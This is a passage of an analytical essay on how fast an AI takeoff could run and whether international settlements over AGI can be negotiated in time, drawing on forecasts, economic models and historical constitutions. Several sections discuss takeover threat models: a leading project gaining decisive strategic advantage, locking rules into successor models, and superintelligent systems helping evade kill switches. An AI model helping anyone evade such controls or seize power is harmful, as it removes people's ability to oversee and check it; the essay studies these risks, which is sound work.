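*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, forecasts when AI will be able to do the work of AI researchers, but not how long it would take to get from there to superintelligence. Even the date is hard to predict. A better-known model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a parameter that controls whether the length of the tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter alone can move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

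The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by what a company would choose. An automated coder exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A superhuman AI researcher exists when the company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. A takeoff, as used here, starts at about that point.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman coders, superhuman researchers and superintelligence all arrive within months of each other in 2027. The *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published that December, put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A Japanese trade-press article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), gives the representative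 dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. The roughly three years between those dates are only an approximate forecast of the takeoff's length, because the interval starts at coding automation, some way before the takeoff. The gap between two typical dates can also differ from the typical gap if coding automation and the later milestones tend to arrive early together.

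Forecasts shortened again during 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

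The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when events take longer. He reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause.

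### How the feedback loop works

A company uses its best AI system for research work, such as writing code, running experiments and choosing which ideas to test. This produces better algorithms, so the same chips can train a more capable system, which the company then uses for the next round of research. Better software can be used in the next round almost at once, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first.

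Each round leaves the company with a stronger workforce but harder problems, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements early. Progress speeds up only if the stronger workforce more than makes up for them. In most fields it hasn't. Agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have all needed ever more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a formula. They measure algorithmic efficiency by the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, so halving the computing power doubles the efficiency. Their "self-sustaining acceleration" means that progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and chips stays fixed. In simplified notation, efficiency accelerates in this way when

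r × u × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is 1, doubling research effort every year doubles efficiency every year. The second term, u, is the proportional increase in a company's research effort from one more point of AI capability. The third, c, is the number of points capability rises each time efficiency grows about 2.7 times (one unit of its natural logarithm). If the product of the three is below 1, AI still helps, but progress slows down unless the company adds people or chips. At exactly 1 the growth rate stays constant, and above 1 it rises even without more people or chips.

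Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency lets the same chips do about twice as much of it. The condition for the loop to accelerate then simplifies to r being above 1.

This simple case also implies that the takeoff has a finite length. Each doubling of efficiency takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. The pace reaches ten times its starting level after 90 per cent of that period, and a hundred times after 99 per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors use "intelligence explosion" only for this kind of growth, a much narrower meaning than the one used here. Real growth has limits, so some constraint outside the formula has to end the acceleration.

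The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than such models suggest. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he emphasizes the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes, and describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Suppose a trip takes at least three months. Then at most four fit in a year, however much each one achieves, and a takeoff that needs six lasts at least eighteen months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models this delay separately from the strength of the feedback and the growing difficulty of research. A strong loop with a long delay could take a while to show up in the data.

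### Forecasts of the pace

The most prominent recent estimate comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They take r from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, provided nothing else slowed it.

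A takeoff could be this fast because of full automation. If AI systems matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single company's chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028, and they think full automation within the next few years is a serious possibility. They say the size and duration of any speedup remain uncertain.

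*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) models AI progress from the point when AI can fully automate AI research, considering only improvements in software. The result depends on the initial speedup from automation, the return to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its effective limits. The paper concludes that the explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but that compressing more than ten years into one is somewhat unlikely. The distance to the limits is the weakest input, since the estimate came from interviewing people and asking others to review the results. Replying to a reader, one author agreed that the uncertainty about this distance was far larger than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

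MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific, technological and intellectual development into years or months. Their best-known illustration is a century of progress in a decade, an average of ten times the normal pace. That pace applies to technology in general, including medicine and materials, whereas Chan and colleagues' tenfold figure is for AI itself. AI could improve very quickly for a year before it changed much in hospitals or factories, so the two forecasts could be right about different periods.

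### What could slow a takeoff down

Experiments to improve AI need computing power. If that need must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows whether it must grow that fast. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate from quite small ones, and AI researchers might get better at it.

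Better algorithms may also need more chips before they help. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computing power. AI researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but once efficiency had caught up with computing power, capability would stop rising until the company got more chips. Algorithmic progress has so far been faster in large systems than in small ones, which is some evidence for a milder version of this effect. But this may only be because researchers expected to have more chips each year and so looked for algorithms suited to large systems.

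Training a large system from scratch also takes time, currently three months or more. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, examined this delay and the cost of experiments, and found possible ways around both. For example, developers can keep improving a system after its main training, and more efficient algorithms shorten the training itself. It is unclear how far such methods can go. This matters a great deal for the second stage of a settlement, because people could at least see the individual steps of a takeoff if each took three months.

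Work that AI can't do may slow overall progress. Suppose a process has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI cuts one part's use to almost nothing. The whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, and then improvement stops until AI can help with the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt", and they think these are likely because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of AI research than others. Some parts also have little room to improve, since software that already runs at 50 per cent of its maximum efficiency can only double.

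The acceleration could also be confined to a few fields. AI learns quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, so AI research might speed up while the need for laboratory results still slows biology. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Even a narrow takeoff in software and cyberattack could be serious for a country outside the project.

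A chip shortage might lengthen a takeoff without preventing it. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two slower feedback loops that could still happen even if the software loop never starts or soon plateaus. In one, AI improves chip technology, and in the other it also improves the whole chain of physical production. These loops might start more gradually, since companies have to build factories, but they could later become very fast. A software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one driven by physical production would spread it across more of them, which affects who can still bargain.

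Politics already limits physical growth. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*. Investors might also be unable to keep increasing their spending if the wider economy grows too slowly to support it. These constraints would matter less if a company could get through most of a takeoff with the chips it already had.

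### The evidence so far

AI companies already use AI for much of their research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Both figures come from the company, and neither measures how much AI speeds up research, because the work left to humans may take as long as before.

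Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the speed of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI builds from many AI tests. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes r equal to 1, and they estimate that c is about 6.5. With these values, the loop accelerates by itself if one extra point on the index raises research productivity by about 15 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so for the loop to accelerate by itself under this model, switching to the newer system would have to make Anthropic's researchers about 15 per cent more productive.

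Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by 9 per cent. This assumes that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025 and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's engineers report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from that month. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be 2 to 4 per cent each. But these are averages over more than a year, and the gain from each point seems to be growing, so the current gain may be higher.

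The result also depends heavily on r. With the values Chan and colleagues use, the threshold would fall from 15 per cent to about 13 per cent at the bottom of their range and 8 per cent at the top. A gain of 9 per cent a point would be enough in the most favourable case, but this is weak evidence that the loop already sustains itself, because it requires both a high r and an optimistic survey. Still, the distance to the threshold is small compared with the errors in the estimates. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, and think newer systems are probably approaching it. In a note about the economics paper, METR (2026) lists several reasons why an acceleration could fizzle out. It does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and says it cannot rule out an "extended and rapid acceleration".

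The newest estimate points towards a faster pace. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, which implies that AI alone had multiplied the pace by about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The estimate covers only one company and has a wide range. The pace may also stop rising, since AI could double the speed of research and then stall at the parts it cannot do. Still, this is the first outside estimate to suggest that the loop has had a large effect, and forecasters were right to take it seriously.

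Direct tests of AI models as researchers have been less impressive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1 per cent took a person roughly 16 hours. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026, and they made only small contributions. The models had a hard starting point because humans had already found the easy gains, but AI models doing research in a takeoff would face the same problem once the early gains were made. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI research to an orchard in which robots have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

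Current evidence supports a pace of about double at one leading company. The tenfold pace is still a projection, and it would require full automation, a return to research above 1 and no serious bottleneck. A takeoff could plausibly last less than a year or most of a decade, and a planner can't safely assume either.

### From calendar time to years of progress

Multiplying a second stage's calendar time by the pace of change makes it comparable with a takeoff. At ten times the old pace, a two-year second stage spans twenty years of change. The table applies this calculation to some of the processes described earlier, at ten times the old pace and at the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic.

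| Process | Calendar time | Progress at twice the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's original drafting period, 2005 | 6.5 months | 1 year | 5 years |
| Japan's whole process, 1946 | 8 months | 1.3 years | 7 years |
| Limit for South Africa's assembly | 2 years | 4 years | 20 years |
| South Africa's interim constitution in force | 2 years 9 months | 5.5 years | 28 years |
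| MacAskill's limit after AGI | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Nepal's interim constitution in force | 8 years 8 months | 17 years | 87 years |

In 2023 the best AI systems could complete research tasks that took human experts seconds, according to Chan and colleagues, and by 2026 they could complete tasks that took hours to days. At ten times that pace, the same amount of progress would take less than four months. Iraq's assembly took longer than that to arrange for Sunni Arabs to join the drafting committee.

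The figure also depends on the assumed normal pace of progress. In MacAskill's example, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. That equals about ten and a half years of progress if efficiency normally triples annually, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. They also cite a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic improvements together, which would make the same gain equal to five years of progress.

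A takeoff would not start at full speed, so a two-year second stage that began along with it would contain less than twenty years of progress. If each doubling of the pace is quicker than the last, and the pace levels off after reaching ten times its starting level at eighteen months, those eighteen months would contain a little under four years of progress. The next six months would contain five, for a total of about nine. Negotiators who judged the speed of change by their first year would badly underestimate the second year. If they began the second stage after the pace had already reached ten times its starting level, they would face the full twenty years of progress.

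These are years of AI progress, and societies would change more slowly. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that AI systems thinking at a hundred times human speed would not produce centuries of social progress in a year, because people would still think at the ordinary speed. He expects social progress to be faster than it is today but slower than that, because people would have AI assistants to help them. The technology that a constitution had to govern could change several times while its drafters were still consulting.

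## Why might a second stage come too late?

A second stage comes too late if some of the parties lose the power to affect the outcome before that stage ends. This can happen early in a long takeoff. If one government gained sole control of AI-run armed forces in the second year of a six-year takeoff, the parties would have had at most two years to reach a settlement. After a ten-month takeoff, several countries might still be able to shut down the data centres that run the most powerful systems, and they could keep bargaining for as long as that remained true. Speed still matters, because a faster takeoff gives everyone less time to respond to a shift in power.

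### Promises under shifting power

Political scientists have studied this problem as a cause of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments may still fail to reach one. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement.

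The trust problem arises even if everyone has full information and nobody is unusually greedy. A state that is growing stronger can promise to be moderate later, but by then it will be able to insist on better terms, and no higher authority can enforce that promise. The declining state can foresee this and may attack now because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects the other state to attack it.

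One of Fearon's examples is the outbreak of war in 1914. Austrian and German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger the Austro-Hungarian Empire. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint to avoid a war, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so making it would have been pointless. Fearon thinks this problem made Germany much more willing to risk a war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

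Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same logic in coups, civil wars and democratic transitions. It can apply wherever parties divide something over time, cannot bind themselves to an agreement, and can each use some wasteful form of power to secure a share. This describes both the members of an AI treaty and rival groups within one country.

### A worked example

Suppose a leading country and a follower have 100 units of value to divide, 20 during the first stage and 80 under the final settlement. A party's fallback is what it could get without the other's agreement. At the start, the follower's fallback is 40, because it could obstruct the project, perhaps with an embargo or sabotage. The leader would then get 50, and the other 10 would be wasted.

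The leader offers the follower 8 units during the first stage and 35 in the final settlement. The follower's total of 43 is better than 40, and the leader's 57 is better than 50, so both should accept.

Now suppose the follower's position collapses during the first stage. When the second stage starts, the follower could get only 10 of the remaining 80 by obstructing, while the leader could get 65 and 5 would be wasted. The leader no longer has to offer 35, because the follower will accept slightly more than 10.

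| Outcome | Leader gets | Follower gets | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 57 | 43 | 0 |
| The leader cuts its final offer to 10 after the shift | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| The follower obstructs at the start | 50 | 40 | 10 |

The follower can foresee this, so it treats the promise of 35 as worth about 10. A bigger promise would not help, because after the shift the leader could take 65 by breaking the agreement, so it can credibly promise no more than 15 of the 80. Even if it also handed over all 20 units from the first stage, the follower could expect no more than 35 in total. The follower will therefore demand more at the outset than the first stage can provide, and obstruct if it doesn't get it. Both sides then do worse than they would have under the proposed agreement.

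Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails if the rising party's fallback improves by more than the parties would save by avoiding the fight. Here the leader's fallback rises by 15, from 50 to 65, while avoiding obstruction saves only 10. If the same gain came in several small steps, with a new bargain after each, the follower would still lose ground but might never have a good enough reason to obstruct.

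For war between two patient states, the condition becomes

s × (1 − d) > d

where s is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the stakes that war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, the chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before the declining state prefers to fight. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. The model therefore suggests that most followers would choose cheaper kinds of obstruction than all-out war. But it assumes that each state simply weighs up its expected share. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, warn that governments which feared for their country's survival might see the risk of nuclear war as a price worth paying.

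The first stage may itself shift bargaining power. Fearon describes how Finland refused in 1939 to give Stalin a few tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Likewise, a country that closed its own frontier AI programme to join MacAskill's project would have less to go back to if the final terms were bad.

### Why interim constitutions face this less often

The balance of power usually shifted more slowly under interim constitutions. The decline of Nepal's Maoists between 2007 and 2015 resembles the gradual version of the worked example, in which the weaker side makes concessions but never has a strong enough reason to break off.

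Sunni Arabs in Iraq lost their leverage on a single day in October 2005, when the constitution passed and left them with only a promise that it would be reviewed.

Power in South Africa also shifted suddenly, with the election of April 1994. But everyone knew the date well in advance, and the minority parties had secured their guarantees before they gave up control. Their supporters also kept much of the country's wealth and many senior posts in the army and civil service, so their fallback stayed well above 10. A fast AI takeoff could bring a loss of leverage as sudden as the one in Iraq, on a date that nobody knows beforehand.

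### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Forethought assumes that developers can reliably make AI follow the rules they set. The project's governing board would have the final say over those rules, so it would control the project's AI systems and the systems they go on to build. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

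Forethought suggests, in examples it calls speculative, that the project might then automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could give power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to.

The argument depends on progress being fast, sustained and concentrated. If progress is slow, other countries have time to respond. If it is fast but soon stops, as in the "growth spurts" described earlier, the leader may gain too little to dominate. And if the leader depends on outsiders for chips or factories, they can demand something in return. Forethought claims only that the evidence can't rule out all three conditions holding.

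A private company is the kind of organisation least likely to become a world government, because its own government can monitor it and take it over. Nobody has comparable power over a government project, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment to get access to the model. Those threats would work less well against a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. A multilateral project would therefore protect its members from each other but leave outsiders with less leverage.

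Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt the argument. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world". Patell and Guest also think it unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, since the leader would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to an acceptable level. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts worry AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. Fearon has replied that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. Other writers expect espionage to erode any lead. By contrast, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, gives a country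 that develops superintelligence alone a more than 50 per cent chance of a decisive advantage.

Deterrence would help some parties much more than others. Of the nine founding members in MacAskill's draft, only the United States and the United Kingdom have nuclear weapons. Deterrence also protects a country mainly from conquest. China could deter an invasion and still have no way to get a share of an economy that had outgrown its own, or a say in how the leader's AI behaves. It could become too late to negotiate either of these even if the world-government argument is wrong.

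### Events that could close the window

Rulers have always needed soldiers willing to obey them, and automated armed forces would remove that limit on their power. Workers would similarly lose leverage in an automated economy. The South African trade unions' national strike in 1996 mattered because the country needed their labour. Rival states would lose their leverage over the leading state once their armed forces and cyberattacks could no longer do it serious harm.

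Control over the rules that AI systems follow could end the chance for a second stage less visibly. Developers set out these rules in a document called a model specification, or constitution, and train the system to follow it. As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, whoever controls the specification may also shape later systems. Patell and Guest point out that a method for carrying rules reliably through many generations of AI would be very hard to develop, and that people could use it to lock in malicious principles as easily as good ones. Once AI runs the army and the administration, people who object to the specification may be able to appeal only to those who wrote it.

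Claims on new resources could come later but be just as hard to undo. Forethought mentions that the leading project might take control of resources in space and stop others from doing the same. A settlement can divide these resources while nobody holds them, but once the project controls them, negotiators would have to persuade it to give some up, which is much harder.

Other events would remove particular kinds of leverage. A chip embargo stops working once the leader can make everything it needs, and a threat to build a rival AI fails once the leader can sabotage the attempt.

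The leader may also lose its reason to bargain while the others still have power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize complete control of the government. But as it becomes clearer who stands to gain massive power from AI, those people will do more to keep and extend that power, and restrictions that would have been easy to agree on earlier may become impossible.

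### Five years after AGI

Some of these events could come before the five years in MacAskill's draft treaty begin. Under the treaty's demanding definition of AGI, employers could in principle replace most workers by then. The project would also have had to give its AI systems a specification before using them. The second stage might change that specification, but its drafters would be starting from rules already in force.

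Armies and resource claims depend more on how fast the project can build physical things. MacAskill considers a scenario in which American leaders take seriously the possibility that the economy will double every year. After five years, the leader's economy would be 32 times as large, and a country that started at the same size and did not grow would have about 3 per cent of their combined output. If the leader's economy doubled every two years instead, the other country would have about 15 per cent. It would lose much of its leverage in either case, but at the slower pace it would still have a third of the combined output after two years, which might be enough to bargain with.

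Five years could be ample if competitors soon catch up after AGI and its real-world effects arrive slowly, which Forethought lists as one possibility. A second country with comparable AI would keep much of its bargaining power whatever the treaty said. The clause therefore suits a slow or evenly shared transition, but the project's intended monopoly on AGI makes an evenly shared one less likely.

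Countries outside the project would be in the weakest position. Those in good standing would agree not to train large models without permission. In return, they would receive a small share of the equity, access to some of the project's AI, and promises that their sovereignty would be respected and that they would get a fair share of newly valuable resources. The equity and access would have some value immediately, but the two promises would matter most once the leader no longer needed to keep them, as with the 35 units in the worked example.

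### Threats that still work

Weaker parties would have the most leverage before the takeoff or early in it. MacAskill lists threats that other countries could use to get the United States to join a shared project. They could withhold chips or the machines that make them, ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets, or build a rival programme. Some might threaten cyberattacks, strikes on data centres or war. Forethought acknowledges that many of these look unlikely today, but argues that governments would behave differently if they thought they risked total disempowerment. The threats might not need to be very credible if the demands were modest.

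Unlike the other threats, an embargo affects only the supply of new chips and leaves existing ones running. In a software-driven takeoff, the leader might get through most of the takeoff with the chips it already had, so an embargo announced after the takeoff began could come too late. An earlier embargo could be powerful, particularly because very few companies can make the most advanced equipment.

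Threats of force are more dangerous, since they work only if the other side believes them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that great powers will stop rivals from racing to superintelligence, first with cyberattacks on data centres and if necessary with physical strikes. A government would have to judge when to attack. The LessWrong essay notes that satellites can show the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it is running. Rendall and colleagues add that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is stronger.

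A party that can't tell when its leverage will run out has a reason to act early. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), warns that governments may believe the point of no return is very close even if it isn't. Cold War rivals had years to develop hotlines, arms control and shared ideas about deterrence, while the balance in AI could change in weeks or months. Parties can probably best use early threats to win lasting safeguards, because the threats will lose their force.

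### Shared control of the hardware and the model

Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, because this removes the other side's motive to attack. European powers did something similar when they let neighbours make compensating gains after one of them had taken territory. MacAskill's proposals for kill switches, divided model weights and putting half of the project's data centres outside the United States follow the same principle. In the worked example, safeguards that kept the follower's fallback at 35 after the shift would make the promise of 35 credible.

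But the safeguards would have to survive the changes they are meant to control. A kill switch works only while the leader can't disable it or move the system elsewhere, and a superintelligent system might help the leader do either. Someone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a copy made then would be outside the founders' joint control. Using the switches would also do more damage as hospitals, power grids and armies came to depend on the AI. The leader would know that a founder might hesitate to shut down its own economy over a dispute about voting shares.

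The voting rules are another weak point. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions need the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders as well as two-thirds of the votes, but the draft treaty leaves out the founders' requirement. The draft also offers 23 per cent of the equity to outside countries and companies, and companies get no votes. If companies bought all of it and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could take major decisions alone. With the founders' requirement, it would need the support of five of the other eight founders.

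### Restraint by the leader

The leader could try to make its own promises believable. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point out that incentives that restrain a country today may matter little to one with overwhelming power, and that the people in charge may change, or change their minds, once domination is within reach.

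These difficulties weaken most of the usual ways to make a promise credible. A public commitment works because breaking it is embarrassing, but voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what other governments thought. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, so it would be willing to spend the same amount and wait.

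Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into an AI's model specification might send a useful signal. But other countries would have to verify that the AI followed it, that nobody had since retrained the model, and that no secret system existed. Developers also can't yet make AI reliably refuse every request of a given kind.

A more unusual option is escrow. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its commitments. Losing the chips would have to matter even to a country that AI had made vastly richer, and the United States might be able to take them back by force. Patell and Guest rate escrow among the more promising mechanisms, although they think the United States is very unlikely to agree to it today. They also suggest returning the escrowed assets a fixed time after AI reaches a defined level,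 which would give other countries a period of relative safety in which to negotiate over the international order.

Imperfect restraint can still be useful. Rivals may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against them, and each doubt makes waiting more attractive. In the worked example, suppose the follower expects the leader to deliver the 35 unless the follower's position collapses. Offered 8 now and 35 later, it would accept if it thought the chance of collapse was 12 per cent or less. If the first stage provided 18 instead of 8, it would accept at up to 52 per cent. A modest safeguard and a larger early offer could together persuade a party to wait when neither would be enough alone, although the party would still be taking a risk based on its own estimate of the odds.

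## Can the final terms be negotiated in advance?

Weaker parties have the most leverage before a takeoff begins, so they have good reason to ask for the final terms then. In a pre-negotiated settlement, the parties agree on those terms, or on limits to them, before the events they will govern. Delegates in the second stage would only have to finish and approve a text, which might take weeks instead of years. The founders of the United Nations came close to this in 1945.

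### How the Allies prepared the UN Charter

Delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco on 25 April 1945 and signed the UN Charter on 26 June. Making a national constitution takes about eight times as long on average. The conference had about 3,500 delegates, advisers and staff, and every part of the Charter needed a two-thirds majority, according to the United Nations' official history page, *The San Francisco Conference*.

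The delegates could work this fast because a few governments had already written most of the text. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, dates the start of American planning to 1939, when Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, began work on a post-war international body. The note, written for Forethought, draws on only 20 hours of research and has not been reviewed by a historian, but its main dates are well documented. The planners largely stopped when the war began and started again in early 1942. A subcommittee then met 45 times in nine months, and President Franklin Roosevelt received a first draft in March 1943. The State Department had almost nobody trained in international organisation, so it recruited political scientists from universities, according to the journal article *The Charter Adopted at San Francisco* (1945).

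| Date | Who took part | What they settled |
|---|---|---|
| October 1943, Moscow | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, China | A public promise to create a general international organisation |
| December 1943, Washington | US State Department | A draft with a small council, a great-power veto on security, an assembly of all members, a secretariat and a court |
| August to October 1944, Dumbarton Oaks | The same four powers | The basic structure, and the Security Council's membership and powers |
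| February 1945, Yalta | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | The veto formula, and which countries could be founding members |
| April to June 1945, San Francisco | Fifty countries | The final text |

The United States sent its plan for the United Nations to Britain, the Soviet Union and China in July 1944, a month before the four powers met at Dumbarton Oaks. Their plans were similar in their fundamentals, but the American one was more detailed and already had the form of a constitution, so the negotiators built on it. They did not agree on how the Security Council would vote, which Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled at Yalta. Procedural decisions needed the votes of any seven of the Council's eleven members. Other decisions also needed the agreement of every permanent member, though a country involved in a dispute had to abstain when the Council tried to settle it peacefully.

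Roosevelt prepared for ratification too. The Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, so he brought senior Republicans into the planning, and both houses of Congress endorsed the idea of a new organisation in 1943. The State Department sent the Dumbarton Oaks text to more than 1.25 million people. In December 1944, 43 per cent of Americans had heard of Dumbarton Oaks, and by April 1945, 94 per cent knew about the San Francisco conference. The United States deposited its ratification six weeks after the signing, and the Charter came into force on 24 October. Americans could read the main provisions more than eight months before the signing, whereas Iraqis in 2005 had less than two months between the draft and the vote.

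Early planning made the conference short, but about three years and five months still passed between the start of serious planning in early 1942 and the signing. If governments began the same process for AI in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, they would sign in mid-2030. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### What the other countries could change

The four sponsoring powers could veto changes to their draft. The State Department chose which American campaign groups could attend, and left out both isolationists and supporters of world government. The groups that attended won three changes to the Charter: a mention of education, which gave the UN some responsibility for it; a mention of human rights, with provision for a commission on them; and Article 71, which lets non-governmental organisations consult with the UN's Economic and Social Council.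 The groups had no effect on security, the veto or the supervision of colonial territories. Van der Merwe and Hadshar call the three changes modest, but the human rights commission later drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. Even a short final stage can matter if the main draft leaves room for additions.

The delegates left some disputed questions out of the Charter, which has no clause on withdrawing from the UN. A committee adopted a statement that members had a duty to stay, but that the organisation would not force a country to remain if exceptional circumstances drove it out. American officials then told the Senate that each member could judge this for itself but would have to justify its decision to the world.

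Conditions for negotiating the UN Charter in 1945 were unusually favourable. The sponsors were wartime allies, and their planners could learn from the League's failure. Within a few years, the Cold War had made the veto a tool of obstruction. The case is therefore a better guide to MacAskill's coalition of nine friendly founders than to a settlement between the United States and China.

### Bargaining before anyone knows who will lead

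Early terms might also be fairer. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's economic analysis of constitutions, gives the classic argument. People usually know whether they will gain or lose from a single law, but they don't know which side they will be on in the many future decisions that a constitutional rule governs. Even selfish people therefore have a reason to choose a rule they could live with as losers, which makes unanimous agreement more realistic for constitutional rules than for ordinary laws.

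The philosopher John Rawls imagined much deeper uncertainty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their own idea of a good life. Rawls's veil is a thought experiment for working out what is fair, so it doesn't matter that nobody has ever been behind it. Buchanan and Tullock's argument is about what self-interested people would accept, so it works only if the negotiators really are uncertain.

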